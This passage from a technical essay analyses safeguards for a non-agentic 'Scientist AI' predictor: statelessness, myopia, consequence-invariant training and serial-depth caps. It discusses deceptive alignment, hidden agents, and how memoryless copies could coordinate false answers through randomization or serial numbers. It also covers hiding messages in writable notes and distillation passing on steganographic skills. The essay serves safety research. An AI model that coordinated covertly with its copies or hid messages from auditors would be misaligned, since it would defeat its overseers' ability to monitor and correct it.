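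With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%. The scoring rule stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed by inflating the second prediction or cooperating with their future selves. Across populations of 10 to 1,000 learners, failures became more common with larger populations and with more frequent replacement.

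Part of the explanation is that a selection step every few rounds can reward the delayed benefits of cooperation. But learners also failed when selection came after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it collects the benefit of that earlier move and looks more successful.

The same effect appeared without any population in Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each move. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, although it too counted only the current reward. This required a contrived start, in which the previous move was set to "cooperate" and the learner had one artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

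To remedy the problem, Krueger and colleagues used context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner receives any delayed benefit. In most settings, this brought failures close to the level of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and a selection step after every round, cooperation still reached as much as 20%. In the Q-learning runs, context swapping prevented the problem completely.

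The remedy failed in a more complex simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. This result shows that a change in the selection process can increase such shifts. The simulation can't show how often they happen in real services, because Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of them into it.

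These learners were tiny and could not plan. This makes the result more relevant to inference networks, because it means that behaviour with long-term effects doesn't require the ability to plan. If a company released several versions of a forecasting network each year and kept those with the best records, it would tend to keep a version that happened to make events more predictable, even if every version was stateless. Scientist AI's rule of consequence-invariant training forbids choosing among saved versions by their errors after release. That rule provides the protection here, and the lack of memory adds very little.

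### The debate about myopia

AI safety researchers call a system myopic if its objective covers only its current answer or episode. A stateless network, which keeps no memory between queries, isn't necessarily myopic, because its weights can encode a long-term goal. A network with memory could still be myopic if it used that memory only to improve its current answer.

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimization, has argued for myopia as a defence against deceptive alignment. A network whose objective covered only the current answer would gain nothing by behaving well in training and waiting for a later chance to act differently. It is difficult to make training produce such an objective and then to confirm that it has.

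Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, described myopia in 2019 as a form of partial agency. A good predictor adjusts its beliefs to fit the world but doesn't adjust the world to fit its beliefs. Demski considered it an open question when training produces systems that optimize in only one of these directions.

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training does not by itself make a system safer. Suppose a supervisor scores each action as soon as the system proposes it, and gives high scores to actions with good long-term results. Each score concerns a single action, but the system learns to choose actions for their long-term effects. Ngo also distinguished myopic training from myopic thinking, since one need not produce the other.

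Ngo's objection about supervisors has less force against Scientist AI, because its training score measures distance from a posterior and no supervisor rates the consequences of its answers. But training a network on single queries still doesn't ensure that it thinks only about the current query. A network with a long-term goal gets the same score as an honest one if it gives the same answers in training, so the training neither rewards the goal nor removes it.

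### Copies that never communicate

The goal also determines whether separate instances of a network would work together. If each instance aims to score well on its own query, the instances have different goals and no reason to help one another. But if the goal concerns the world, such as keeping z near 20, all instances share it and can work together without communicating, because each applies the same rule and can expect the others to do so.

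One slightly false forecast usually achieves nothing unless other instances distort theirs too, so a more sophisticated agent that considers only the effects of its own answer may decide that distorting it isn't worth the risk. Another might reason that identical copies will make identical decisions, so it is in effect deciding for all of them. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma played against a past self. The correlation that Krueger and colleagues found suggests that training could favour the cooperative pattern even in a network that never reasons about copies.

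In 2021 Hubinger and Adam Shimi sketched a decision theory meant to block such reasoning. An agent that followed it would treat all other agents, including copies of itself, as beyond its influence. It is unclear how anyone would train a network to follow this theory or verify that it did.

Copies have more trouble when a plan needs them to do different things. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 instances has to give a false answer, because a plan with no false answers would fail and more than one would attract attention. If the queries give the instances no agreed way to choose which one acts, the best each can do is to act with a probability of 1 in 1,000, using some arbitrary detail of its query as a source of randomness. Exactly one instance then acts about 37% of the time, none acts about 37% of the time, and two or more act the remaining 26% of the time.

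If each query carried a serial number, a network without memory could still coordinate its answers by following a rule that picks out a particular query, such as number 417. Designers can make such coordination harder by removing serial numbers, exact times and other labels that the question doesn't need. They can't remove everything that distinguishes one query from another, because the network needs some of those details to answer.

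## What frozen weights and missing memory cost in scientific work

Scientists collect data, propose theories to explain them, run experiments to tell the theories apart, and add the results to the data for the next round. A network that keeps nothing between queries, and whose weights never change in use, can't do this alone, so something outside the network has to store the results from each round.

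### The research cycle around a fixed network

In each cycle of the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, the theory generator network supplies competing theories, another network suggests experiments, and people run the experiments and record the results.

Information theory can measure how well an experiment separates competing theories. Suppose two theories are equally likely, so deciding between them takes one bit of information. An experiment that succeeds 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other yields 0.53 bits on average. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it yields only 0.03 bits. Nobody can calculate the expected information for every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to estimate it from simulated cases. A program samples an experiment, then a relevant theory, then an outcome the theory allows, and uses Scientist AI's probabilities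 to calculate how informative that outcome would be.

New results reach the weights only when a later training run trains a new network on an enlarged dataset. Until then, the deployed network can use a new result only if the scaffold puts it in the query.

Developers could retrain more often, but every run uses computation and produces new weights to check. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous network (an invented figure), a year of weekly runs would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one.

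The cycle also gives each network some influence over its successors' training data, because its probabilities help determine which experiments people run. The 2025 paper suggests excluding any experiment that tampers with the source of the data. In the 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer later predictions, and they do not address deliberate attacks of that kind.

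### Facts, intermediate results and skill

A research group accumulates at least three things: facts, intermediate results and skill. Facts, such as a compound's melting point, can go straight into a query. An ordinary program can store intermediate results, such as half-finished proofs, failed designs and the current probability of each theory, and supply them when needed. Skill is harder to transfer. A chemist who has run hundreds of reactions may guess correctly which one will fail without being able to say why. A neural network normally stores that kind of ability in its weights.

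Skill matters for a real network because it only approximates the Bayesian posterior, and more training on a particular kind of problem can improve the approximation. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would need only the facts, since it already computes the exact posterior and practice couldn't improve it. How much a network loses when its weights are frozen therefore depends on how good its approximation already is.

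### What the record has to contain

A coin of unknown bias shows why facts alone are enough for the ideal reasoner. Suppose that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After h heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

Seven heads in ten flips give a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67, that the next flip is heads. If the next ten flips include six heads, the probability becomes 14/22, or about 0.64. The answer is the same whether someone updates after every flip, reads all twenty results at the end, or sees only the totals of 13 heads and 7 tails. Statisticians call such totals a sufficient statistic because the rest of the record doesn't change the answer. A stateless reasoner loses nothing if each query contains either the full record or a sufficient summary.

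The latest estimate alone isn't enough to update correctly on new data. With a uniform prior, one head in one flip and seven heads in ten flips both give a 2/3 probability of heads. If two of the next ten flips are heads, the probability falls to 0.31 in the first case but only to 0.45 in the second. Someone who had only "0.67" in a notebook couldn't tell which answer was right.

AI agents also perform worse when their memories have similar omissions. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent whose memory attaches probabilities to its conclusions. The agent succeeded on 59.88% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. When its memory kept the conclusions but dropped the probabilities, its success rate fell to 28.71% because it acted on overconfident and often incorrect memories.

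Even the totals of heads and tails are sufficient only if the coin's bias stays constant. Ten heads followed by ten tails give the same totals as a well-mixed sequence, but anyone who saw the order would suspect that someone had swapped the coin. Scientists often face the same problem, because a summary that contains everything relevant to today's theories may omit what a future theory needs, so it is safer to keep the raw record.

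The query should also describe how the data were gathered. Scientist AI's training dataset records both that a statement is true and that it was selected for observation, but a statement in a query is treated only as true. If a laboratory passed on only the flips it found interesting, the query needs to include that fact, or the network may treat them as a fair sample.

### The price of rereading

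Suppose that a stateless network rereads the whole record after each of 1,000 experiments. It reads one record after the first experiment, two after the second, and so on, for a total of

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = (1,000 × 1,001) / 2 = 500,500

A system that keeps a running summary reads each record once, for a total of 1,000 readings. Doubling the number of experiments would double that total, but would roughly quadruple the number of readings for a system that rereads earlier records. Retraining the rereading system after every 100 experiments would cut its total to 50,500, since each query would need only the results since the last retraining, but the developer would have to pay for ten training runs.

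Caching makes rereading much cheaper. Many AI services save the computations for a text and charge less when the next query begins with the same text. In the price list *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used for one model, cached text cost a fiftieth as much as new text. At that rate, the 500,500 readings would cost about as much as 11,000 fresh ones. The cache persists between queries, but it contains only what the network would compute again from the same text, so the answer still depends only on the current query.

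Query length is a harder limit, because the 2026 paper defines the Predictor only for queries up to a fixed length. On 49 programming problems, Yuan and colleagues' complete log averaged 543 kilobytes after 50 attempts. At that rate, a thousand attempts would produce about 11 million characters, or roughly 2.7 million tokens.

These limits matter most when experiments are fast. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate requires almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory that gets one result a week can easily have a network reread everything, and it is better able to wait for the next training run than a system that tests thousands of programs a day.

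### Experiments that took memory away

Yuan and colleagues measured what different kinds of memory contribute when the weights stay frozen. Their agent repeatedly writes a program, gets a score and tries to improve on it. A log keeps every program and its results, and the agent can look up to five items from it per round. The agent also rewrites a short set of notes each round. Yuan and colleagues removed parts of this memory and ran each version of the agent for 30 rounds on nine tasks, including packing circles into a square and scheduling database transactions. They divided each score by the best score any version achieved on that task.

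| Memory available | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and searchable log | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Searchable log, with notes erased every round | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Entire history in every query | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Notes and the best earlier attempt | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notes without the log | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| No memory | 0.873 | $0.118 |

The results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. One task was to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle among them was as large as possible. The full system scored 0.945 and the version without notes scored 0.887, but the version without the log and the version without any memory both stalled near 0.633.

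The raw record helped the agent more than its own summary did, as the coin example would suggest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing any memory system against both an agent with no memory and one with the raw record, because a gain over no memory shows only that past information helps. In that comparison, the summary added about two points and access to the raw record added about nine.

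More surprisingly, putting the entire history in every query gave a worse result than letting the agent look things up, and it cost more than twice as much. The Bayesian result assumes a reasoner that makes perfect use of whatever it reads, and language models don't. The loss can be much larger when tasks build on one another. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, replacing an actively managed memory with a long context cut the completion rate from over 80% to about 45%.

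All these systems are agents that choose actions or write programs. A network that only judges hypotheses might lose less under these constraints because it doesn't have to generate the next attempt, but the system around it would still need a memory of failed attempts.

### Changing the weights in the middle of a problem

Storing earlier attempts doesn't make the network itself better at the problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) therefore kept training a language model while it worked on a single problem, using the scores of its attempts as the reward. Each run made 25,600 attempts and cost about $500.

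One problem was to write a fast program for a matrix operation used to predict protein structures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the weight updates and the reuse of earlier attempts separately and together. The table gives the running time of the best program in microseconds.

| | Built on earlier attempts | Started afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights updated | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Weights frozen | 2,061 | 5,352 |

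Reusing earlier attempts cut the time by 61% even with frozen weights. Updating the weights achieved almost nothing by itself, but it cut the time by a further 42% when the model could also build on earlier attempts. Together, the two methods beat the best human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds. The frozen model had not beaten it. These are single runs on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

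The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. On removing noise from measurements of gene activity, the full method scored 0.71 and 0.73 on two datasets, while OpenEvolve, a search program that stores attempts and leaves the weights frozen, scored 0.70 and 0.71. On a combinatorics problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where the aim is to prove the lowest possible upper bound, the full method reached 0.380876. The frozen model reached 0.380906 with no memory and a worse 0.380965 inside OpenEvolve, whose queries grew so long that many answers were cut off.

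Scientist AI's Predictor couldn't use this method as it stands, because the reward depends on what happens when a computer runs the model's output, and consequence-invariant training forbids such feedback. The Predictor might still gain some skill without it. The 2025 paper distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data from uncertainty due to too little computation, and argues that further training on synthetic examples can reduce the latter. It also suggests revising the network at run time, using examples generated to repair a weakness that an attacker is exploiting. This would relax the rule that weights stay frozen, but nothing would carry over to the next query if the scaffold discarded the revised weights after each one. It is not yet known whether such training could match the gains from real feedback.

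Frozen weights are less of a competitive handicap than they may seem, because most AI systems in use today have them too. The alternative is continual learning, in which a network keeps learning from a changing stream of experience. Much of the research on it is about keeping networks from forgetting old abilities as they learn new ones. Scientist AI's slower cycle reduces that risk because each enlarged dataset includes the old one, but the next network has to learn from the whole dataset. If continual learning became reliable, rival systems would gain an advantage that Scientist AI's designers had deliberately given up.

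### Skills that can be written down

Some skills can be written down, so a frozen network can acquire them from a file. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen AI agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. They restarted each agent and reset the island every hour, so only the agent's own files carried over. They then gave one-hour tasks to these agents and to thirteen others with empty files.

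Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The island starts with only enough blocks for two such towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more blocks, and almost all the experienced agents had discovered this. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other three tasks stayed the same.

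The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this false belief significantly increased the height of its tallest tower. People can find and correct such an error far more easily in a text file than in a network's weights, but someone still has to notice it, and this agent kept the belief through repeated restarts.

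Cloos and colleagues describe continual learning as a major open challenge and present written memory as a fast-growing way around it. Written memory works best for knowledge that can be put into instructions, such as how to make more blocks. The matrix experiment suggests that changing the weights can add something that a store of past attempts doesn't.

### What 10,000 agents shared

The largest recent example combined all three kinds of accumulation. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, and they could message one another. OpenAI also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from separate groups and put them into new prompts.

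Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and, partway through, replaced their model with a version that had received further training. The agents had new facts, shared intermediate results and probably more skill from the replacement model. OpenAI reports no comparison run without one or more of these, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the success. Still, a leading laboratory used shared memory heavily on one of its hardest problems.

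A readable memory can quickly grow too large for people to read. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read them, or nearly four years of full-time work. Few people could judge a step in such a proof that quickly.

### Keeping the memory outside the network

One compromise is to leave the network stateless and have the scaffold keep a memory that people can read, audit and correct. This could recover much of the lost capability. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, the agent looked up a program it had written 44 rounds earlier, added two new ideas and beat its previous best score.

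Long scientific projects require the ability to pursue a long plan, which a hidden agent would also need. Giving the network a notebook would restore the abilities that statelessness removes, such as counting queries and leaving a half-finished plan for the next instance. The network would still be stateless, but the whole system would not be, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't.

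How much of this risk returns depends largely on who writes the memory. In the nine-task experiments, the agent could rewrite the notes every round. The notes were about two kilobytes long, or 16,000 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for a rounded probability. Text of that length can easily hold a message that looks innocent, and an auditor who can read every word may still miss it.

A stricter memory would contain only measurements, entered by instruments or people. The network could read it but not write to it, and the scaffold would recalculate earlier probabilities when needed instead of storing them. Yuan and colleagues found that erasing the agent's notes lowered the average score only from 0.998 to 0.979, which gives some hope that an agent with this stricter memory would perform nearly as well. But their log contained every program the agent had written as well as the outcomes, and the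 agent chose what to look up. When a fixed rule supplied the best earlier attempt instead, the score was 0.941, even though the agent kept its notes.

Long projects will probably also need to store some of the system's own ideas, such as unfinished proofs and candidate theories. Scientist AI's rule for human text could apply to these too. The scaffold would record that the system had proposed a theory on a certain date, not that the theory was true, and the Predictor would have to judge it again from the evidence each time. This would make it less likely that an old mistake would come to be treated as fact, though a Predictor with a hidden aim could still misjudge the same theory the same way every time.

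## Bounding the computation behind each answer

A network without memory has to do all its work on a query before it outputs its numerical answer, so a cap on computation per query limits that work. Designers hope that a network with barely enough computation to predict well will have none left for making its own plans.

### Four quantities to cap

Designers can cap at least four quantities, and a tight limit on one may hardly affect another:

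- Total arithmetic is the number of additions and multiplications behind an answer, which largely determines what the answer costs.
- The number of layers is how many times the network transforms its internal representation of the query. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer processes all the tokens of the query at once.
- The number of generated tokens is how much text the network writes for itself before answering. Engineers call this text a chain of thought.
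- Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many others run alongside them.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. Someone who keeps a running total does them one after another, for a serial depth of 1,023. If 512 people each add a pair, then 256 people each add a pair of the results, and so on, the serial depth is ten.

A network performs far more computation in series if it writes text before answering. A 100-layer network that answers in one pass performs about 100 layer steps in series. If it first writes 10,000 tokens, the series grows to about a million steps, because each token depends on the ones before it.

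*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a network's serial depth by breaking its calculation into operations on at most two numbers and counting the steps on the longest path from input to output. Its smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies an activation function, which takes two steps. The second takes four because it also needs two rounds of addition, and the output takes three, so the depth is at most nine. By the same method, Google's Gemma 3 1B model has a depth of at most 4,490 and Gemma 3 27B at most 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

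The measure is called "opaque" serial depth because it counts only the stretches of computation between points that people can read. Each written token ends one stretch and starts another. A network that returns only a number, without writing any tokens, has a single stretch from query to answer.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

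depth ≈ L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a query of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the arithmetic in most of the network but raises the depth only to 9,000. Cutting the query to 1,024 tokens lowers it only to 7,900, while halving the layers halves it. A designer who wants to prevent long chains of reasoning should therefore cap layers and written tokens. A cap on arithmetic mostly limits how much the network can do in parallel.

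### The argument that scheming costs too much

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect honest theories to beat theories with a hidden agenda. The first is that an agenda takes extra bits to describe, and ten extra bits cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. An elaborate agenda would need many more.

The second reason is that the inference network never has as much computation as it could use, so working out a takeover plan would make its predictions worse somewhere else. Worse predictions lower the theory's likelihood, which penalizes the agenda a second time.

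Bengio and colleagues use the same limit on computation to explain why chemistry exists alongside quantum physics. Quantum equations should in principle predict how a large molecule behaves, but a network with limited computation can't work through them, so its predictions from them are poor. The approximate posterior therefore favours chemical rules, which are less general but take less computation to use. It should likewise disfavour a theory that needs computation but doesn't improve predictions.

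A factor of 1,024 is small compared with the effect of a large dataset. If a theory with an agenda gave each observation a 1% higher probability than its honest rival did, about 700 observations would cancel the penalty. If the probability were 1% lower instead, they would penalize the theory by about the same factor again. But an agenda that affected only questions unlike anything in the data would not change the likelihood, so only the length penalty would count against it.

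A bigger weakness is that the description-length argument applies to theories, which the system writes in language that people can read. A hidden optimizer in the inference network's weights isn't a theory, so the prior over theories doesn't penalize it.

The argument from scarce computation applies to the weights, because everything the network computes has to share the same layers. But a standard transformer runs all its layers on easy questions as well as hard ones, so it may have spare capacity on the easy ones. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for leaving that capacity unused, because it only adjusts weights within a network of fixed size. Many training methods penalize large weights, but a small circuit that rarely interferes with prediction might survive.

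### When search is the cheaper way to predict

The ten-bit penalty applies between two theories that differ only in the added agenda. Search can also shorten a program by replacing information it would otherwise have to store. Suppose a predictor needs answers to 1,000 kinds of question, and storing a rule for each takes 20 bits, or 20,000 in total. A 2,000-bit search procedure that finds all the answers is 18,000 bits shorter. Ten more bits for a bad search criterion would barely change that saving, although they would still put the procedure at a 1,024 to 1 disadvantage against the same search with a good criterion.

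In his 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger pointed out that a bad criterion might even have a shorter description than the intended one. Many powerful optimizers have short descriptions and simple objectives, and most simple objectives are not what the designers want. Suppose that specifying "report the correct posterior" takes 200 bits and some other goal takes 50. A capable optimizer with the 50-bit goal could work out that predicting well during training would help it later, and it would have a 150-bit advantage on length alone.

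A deceptive optimizer needs extra computation to check whether it is still in training. Selecting for fast programs may therefore work against deception, although selecting for short ones may favour it.

### Whether the smallest circuit can deceive

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the issue of speed in 2018 in *Open question*. He asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that predicts a person's behaviour to a given accuracy could be a daemon, his term for a circuit that pursues its own goals and predicts well only while this serves them.

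Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well couldn't be a daemon. A daemon has to work out that it should predict well. A circuit that predicted without this reasoning would be smaller, and it could never later conclude otherwise. The daemon also has to do the predicting somewhere inside itself, so there should be a smaller circuit that does only that.

The claim is hard to prove because the predicting and the scheming could be as tangled as an encrypted program, in which case no efficient method could separate them. This possibility rules out most of the obvious proofs. Christiano also thought the question mattered mainly as an exercise, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simplicity as well as speed.

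Hubinger's 2019 post argued that the smallest circuit can deceive, in four steps:

1. Assume that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by learning. It searches for a good model of the data in front of it and then runs that model. One such task is to label a new image using a supplied set of labelled images.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
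3. Combine all the tasks into one large task, in which chance decides which of them comes up.
4. The smallest circuit that does well enough on average at the large task is then the same search circuit. When the bad task comes up, it finds the deceptive model and runs it.

The pressure to be small applies to the search procedure but not to the models it finds. Hubinger knew of no training objective that would apply this pressure to the models too.

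One commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other behaviour. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive, there is also a deceptive smallest circuit for a single task, so the argument depends on the two assumptions. Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution, but the smallest circuit could contain one. Hubinger replied that a table of stored solutions grows with every new task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. The commenter accepted that a table would eventually be larger but still expected good heuristics to beat search.

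The first assumption is fairly realistic for an inference network, because a stateless design puts the whole experimental record into the query and the network has to learn from it while answering. A tight cap on serial depth makes the second assumption less likely to hold, because the search could find only models that it can build and test in a few thousand steps. It could still test many of them in parallel.

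### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory sets a more definite limit. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on.

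Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps. Most theorists believe that TC0 circuits, whose depth is fixed, cannot find the final order for lists of every length. A network that can write intermediate steps can solve the problem by writing down the order after each swap and using it to work out the next. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the length of the question, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P.

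These theorems have little bearing on a particular network, because they concern lists of unlimited length. Two consecutive swaps combine into one rearrangement, and two consecutive rearrangements combine into another, so ten rounds of pairing reduce 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement. A 100-layer network may have ample depth for that.

A depth cap is more restrictive for problems with no known parallel shortcut, such as planning in a Markov decision process. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve this problem in general, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. This is the best theoretical support for using a depth cap against hidden agency, since a hidden agent would need to work out a long plan.

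But the support depends on unproved conjectures, and several widely believed conjectures about computation were refuted in October 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *Podcast about the Topic* how an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle. With the help of an Anthropic model, researchers also found ways to solve two other classic problems faster than was thought possible.

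The conjectures that matter here were not refuted that month. Nobody had proved that TC0 is smaller than P, or even smaller than NC1, the class that contains the cup problem, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue dated October 7, includes no such result among its 40 families of theoretical computer science results. The October refutations were much less drastic than a collapse of P into TC0 would be. The new algorithm for one of the two classic problems takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n^2, while a collapse would let a fixed number of parallel steps replace any polynomial-time computation. It is still reasonable to believe that some planning is unavoidably sequential, though perhaps with a little less confidence than before.

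### Search inside a single pass

A network can do useful search within these limits. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with separate code that looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network without that code, when it chooses a move in a single pass.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested a network on difficult puzzles with one best line of play. It used activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal state with the state from another run and measures how the output changes. Patching the squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the current move, which indicates that training had produced look-ahead inside the network.

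A follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), repeated the tests on puzzles that the network seems to solve partway through its layers and then gets wrong. The look-ahead was still there, but learned preferences about moves overrode it. An auditor therefore can't assume that search found inside a network controls its answer, or rule out search because the answer is wrong.

Researchers have also found planning in recurrent networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. These networks apply the same layers several times before each move. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that one of them formed plans internally, and that altering the plans changed what it did. Capping the number of repetitions in such a network also limits its planning.

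Both games reward looking ahead at almost every move. Training on general text seems to teach much less of it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested language models on seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. For example, a model might read that Anna was born in 1962 and that Ben was born in the same year as Anna, then be asked when Ben was born. The models had to answer without writing any intermediate steps, and guessing would be right a third of the time. No model reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The largest runs showed the first signs of the skill, but most of their small advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the problem.

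These models are much smaller than the best current ones, which may well do better. Still, the result shows that a network may get little benefit from its available depth. Following two links takes very few serial steps, and these models had far more available.

### How much reasoning each step allows

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a model tested on whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way connections. The model applies the same layers repeatedly, with a mask that lets information cross at most one connection each time. When the two points were four connections apart, the model performed at chance after three repetitions and was almost always right after four. The same sharp boundary held for paths of up to eight connections.

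The mask enforced this rule, so designers can't expect other networks to follow it. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), a model also repeated its layers, but without such a strict limit. It solved longer chains with each repetition and reached 25 links by the tenth, an average of about two and a half links per repetition. A cap on layers or repetitions limits the number of serial steps, but how much reasoning a network can do in those steps depends on what it learns in training.

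Training can also increase how much reasoning a model does in each pass without changing the pass's serial depth. Developers can teach a model to answer well with written steps, then gradually remove the steps so that it learns to do the same work internally. Amortized inference has a similar purpose. If the same training also produced a hidden agent, some of that agent's reasoning might become faster too.

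### The depth of current models

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in written text has a serial depth above 17,000 between readable tokens. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers have lengthened their models' reasoning mostly by letting them write more text, while depth within a single pass has grown slowly.

Other architectures could change this quickly. In latent reasoning, a network passes its internal state from one step to the next instead of written words. If the 100-layer example took 1,000 such steps, its depth would rise from 8,600 to about 8.6 million, and a person could read none of the intermediate steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a network that can also write to an unreadable memory and use it in later queries has no fixed depth limit. A depth cap on each answer is therefore of little use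 unless the network is also stateless.

It isn't always clear which steps people can read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

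Even smaller increases in depth may make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is substantially less useful for this than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be a significant part of it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, if those were shallower than GPT-4.

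A depth limit is attractive for Scientist AI because auditors can calculate depth from the architecture and the planned use before training begins, without guessing what might be hidden in the finished network. The figure needs some interpretation, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores very high because of a calculation with many sequential steps but very little arithmetic, and Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

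### Plans that training has already made

A depth cap limits what the network can work out while answering, but it doesn't limit training. A run of one million weight updates, each with a forward and a backward pass through 100 layers, performs about 200 million layer steps one after another. If training produced a simple habit, such as understating one kind of risk, the network could act on it in one pass without planning anything.

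The network could also inherit abilities from a deeper one through distillation, a common method in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger system. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model might learn skills this way that it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text. They recommend that companies disclose when they use distillation in this way. Designers who use a system with far more computation to generate training answers for an inference network should apply the same scrutiny to that system.

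The cap should therefore work best against a hidden agent that has to improvise. Given an unfamiliar guardrail query, such an agent would have to infer whether the situation is real, how people will use the answer, and which number would help its plan. Each inference depends on the one before it, and the network also has to produce a believable probability within the same few thousand steps. A hidden agent with a ready-made response to that kind of query would not have this difficulty.

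### What each cap costs

A cap on total arithmetic forces designers to use a smaller network or shorter queries. A smaller network stores less knowledge and can process fewer explanations at once. Designers can recover some of the knowledge with a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues examined one with 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion were active at a time. They automatically calculated its depth as 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, so a network can store a lot of knowledge without being very deep.

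Reducing the number of layers makes it harder to combine facts. A network might have learned which enzyme a drug blocks and which toxin that enzyme breaks down, yet fail to connect the two in one pass. The scaffold could query the network about each link separately, but then someone has to know which links to query.

A ban on written tokens rules out long sequential work, such as tracing a program through 10,000 instructions or deriving a result line by line. The scaffold can often avoid this limit by running the program and putting the result into the query.

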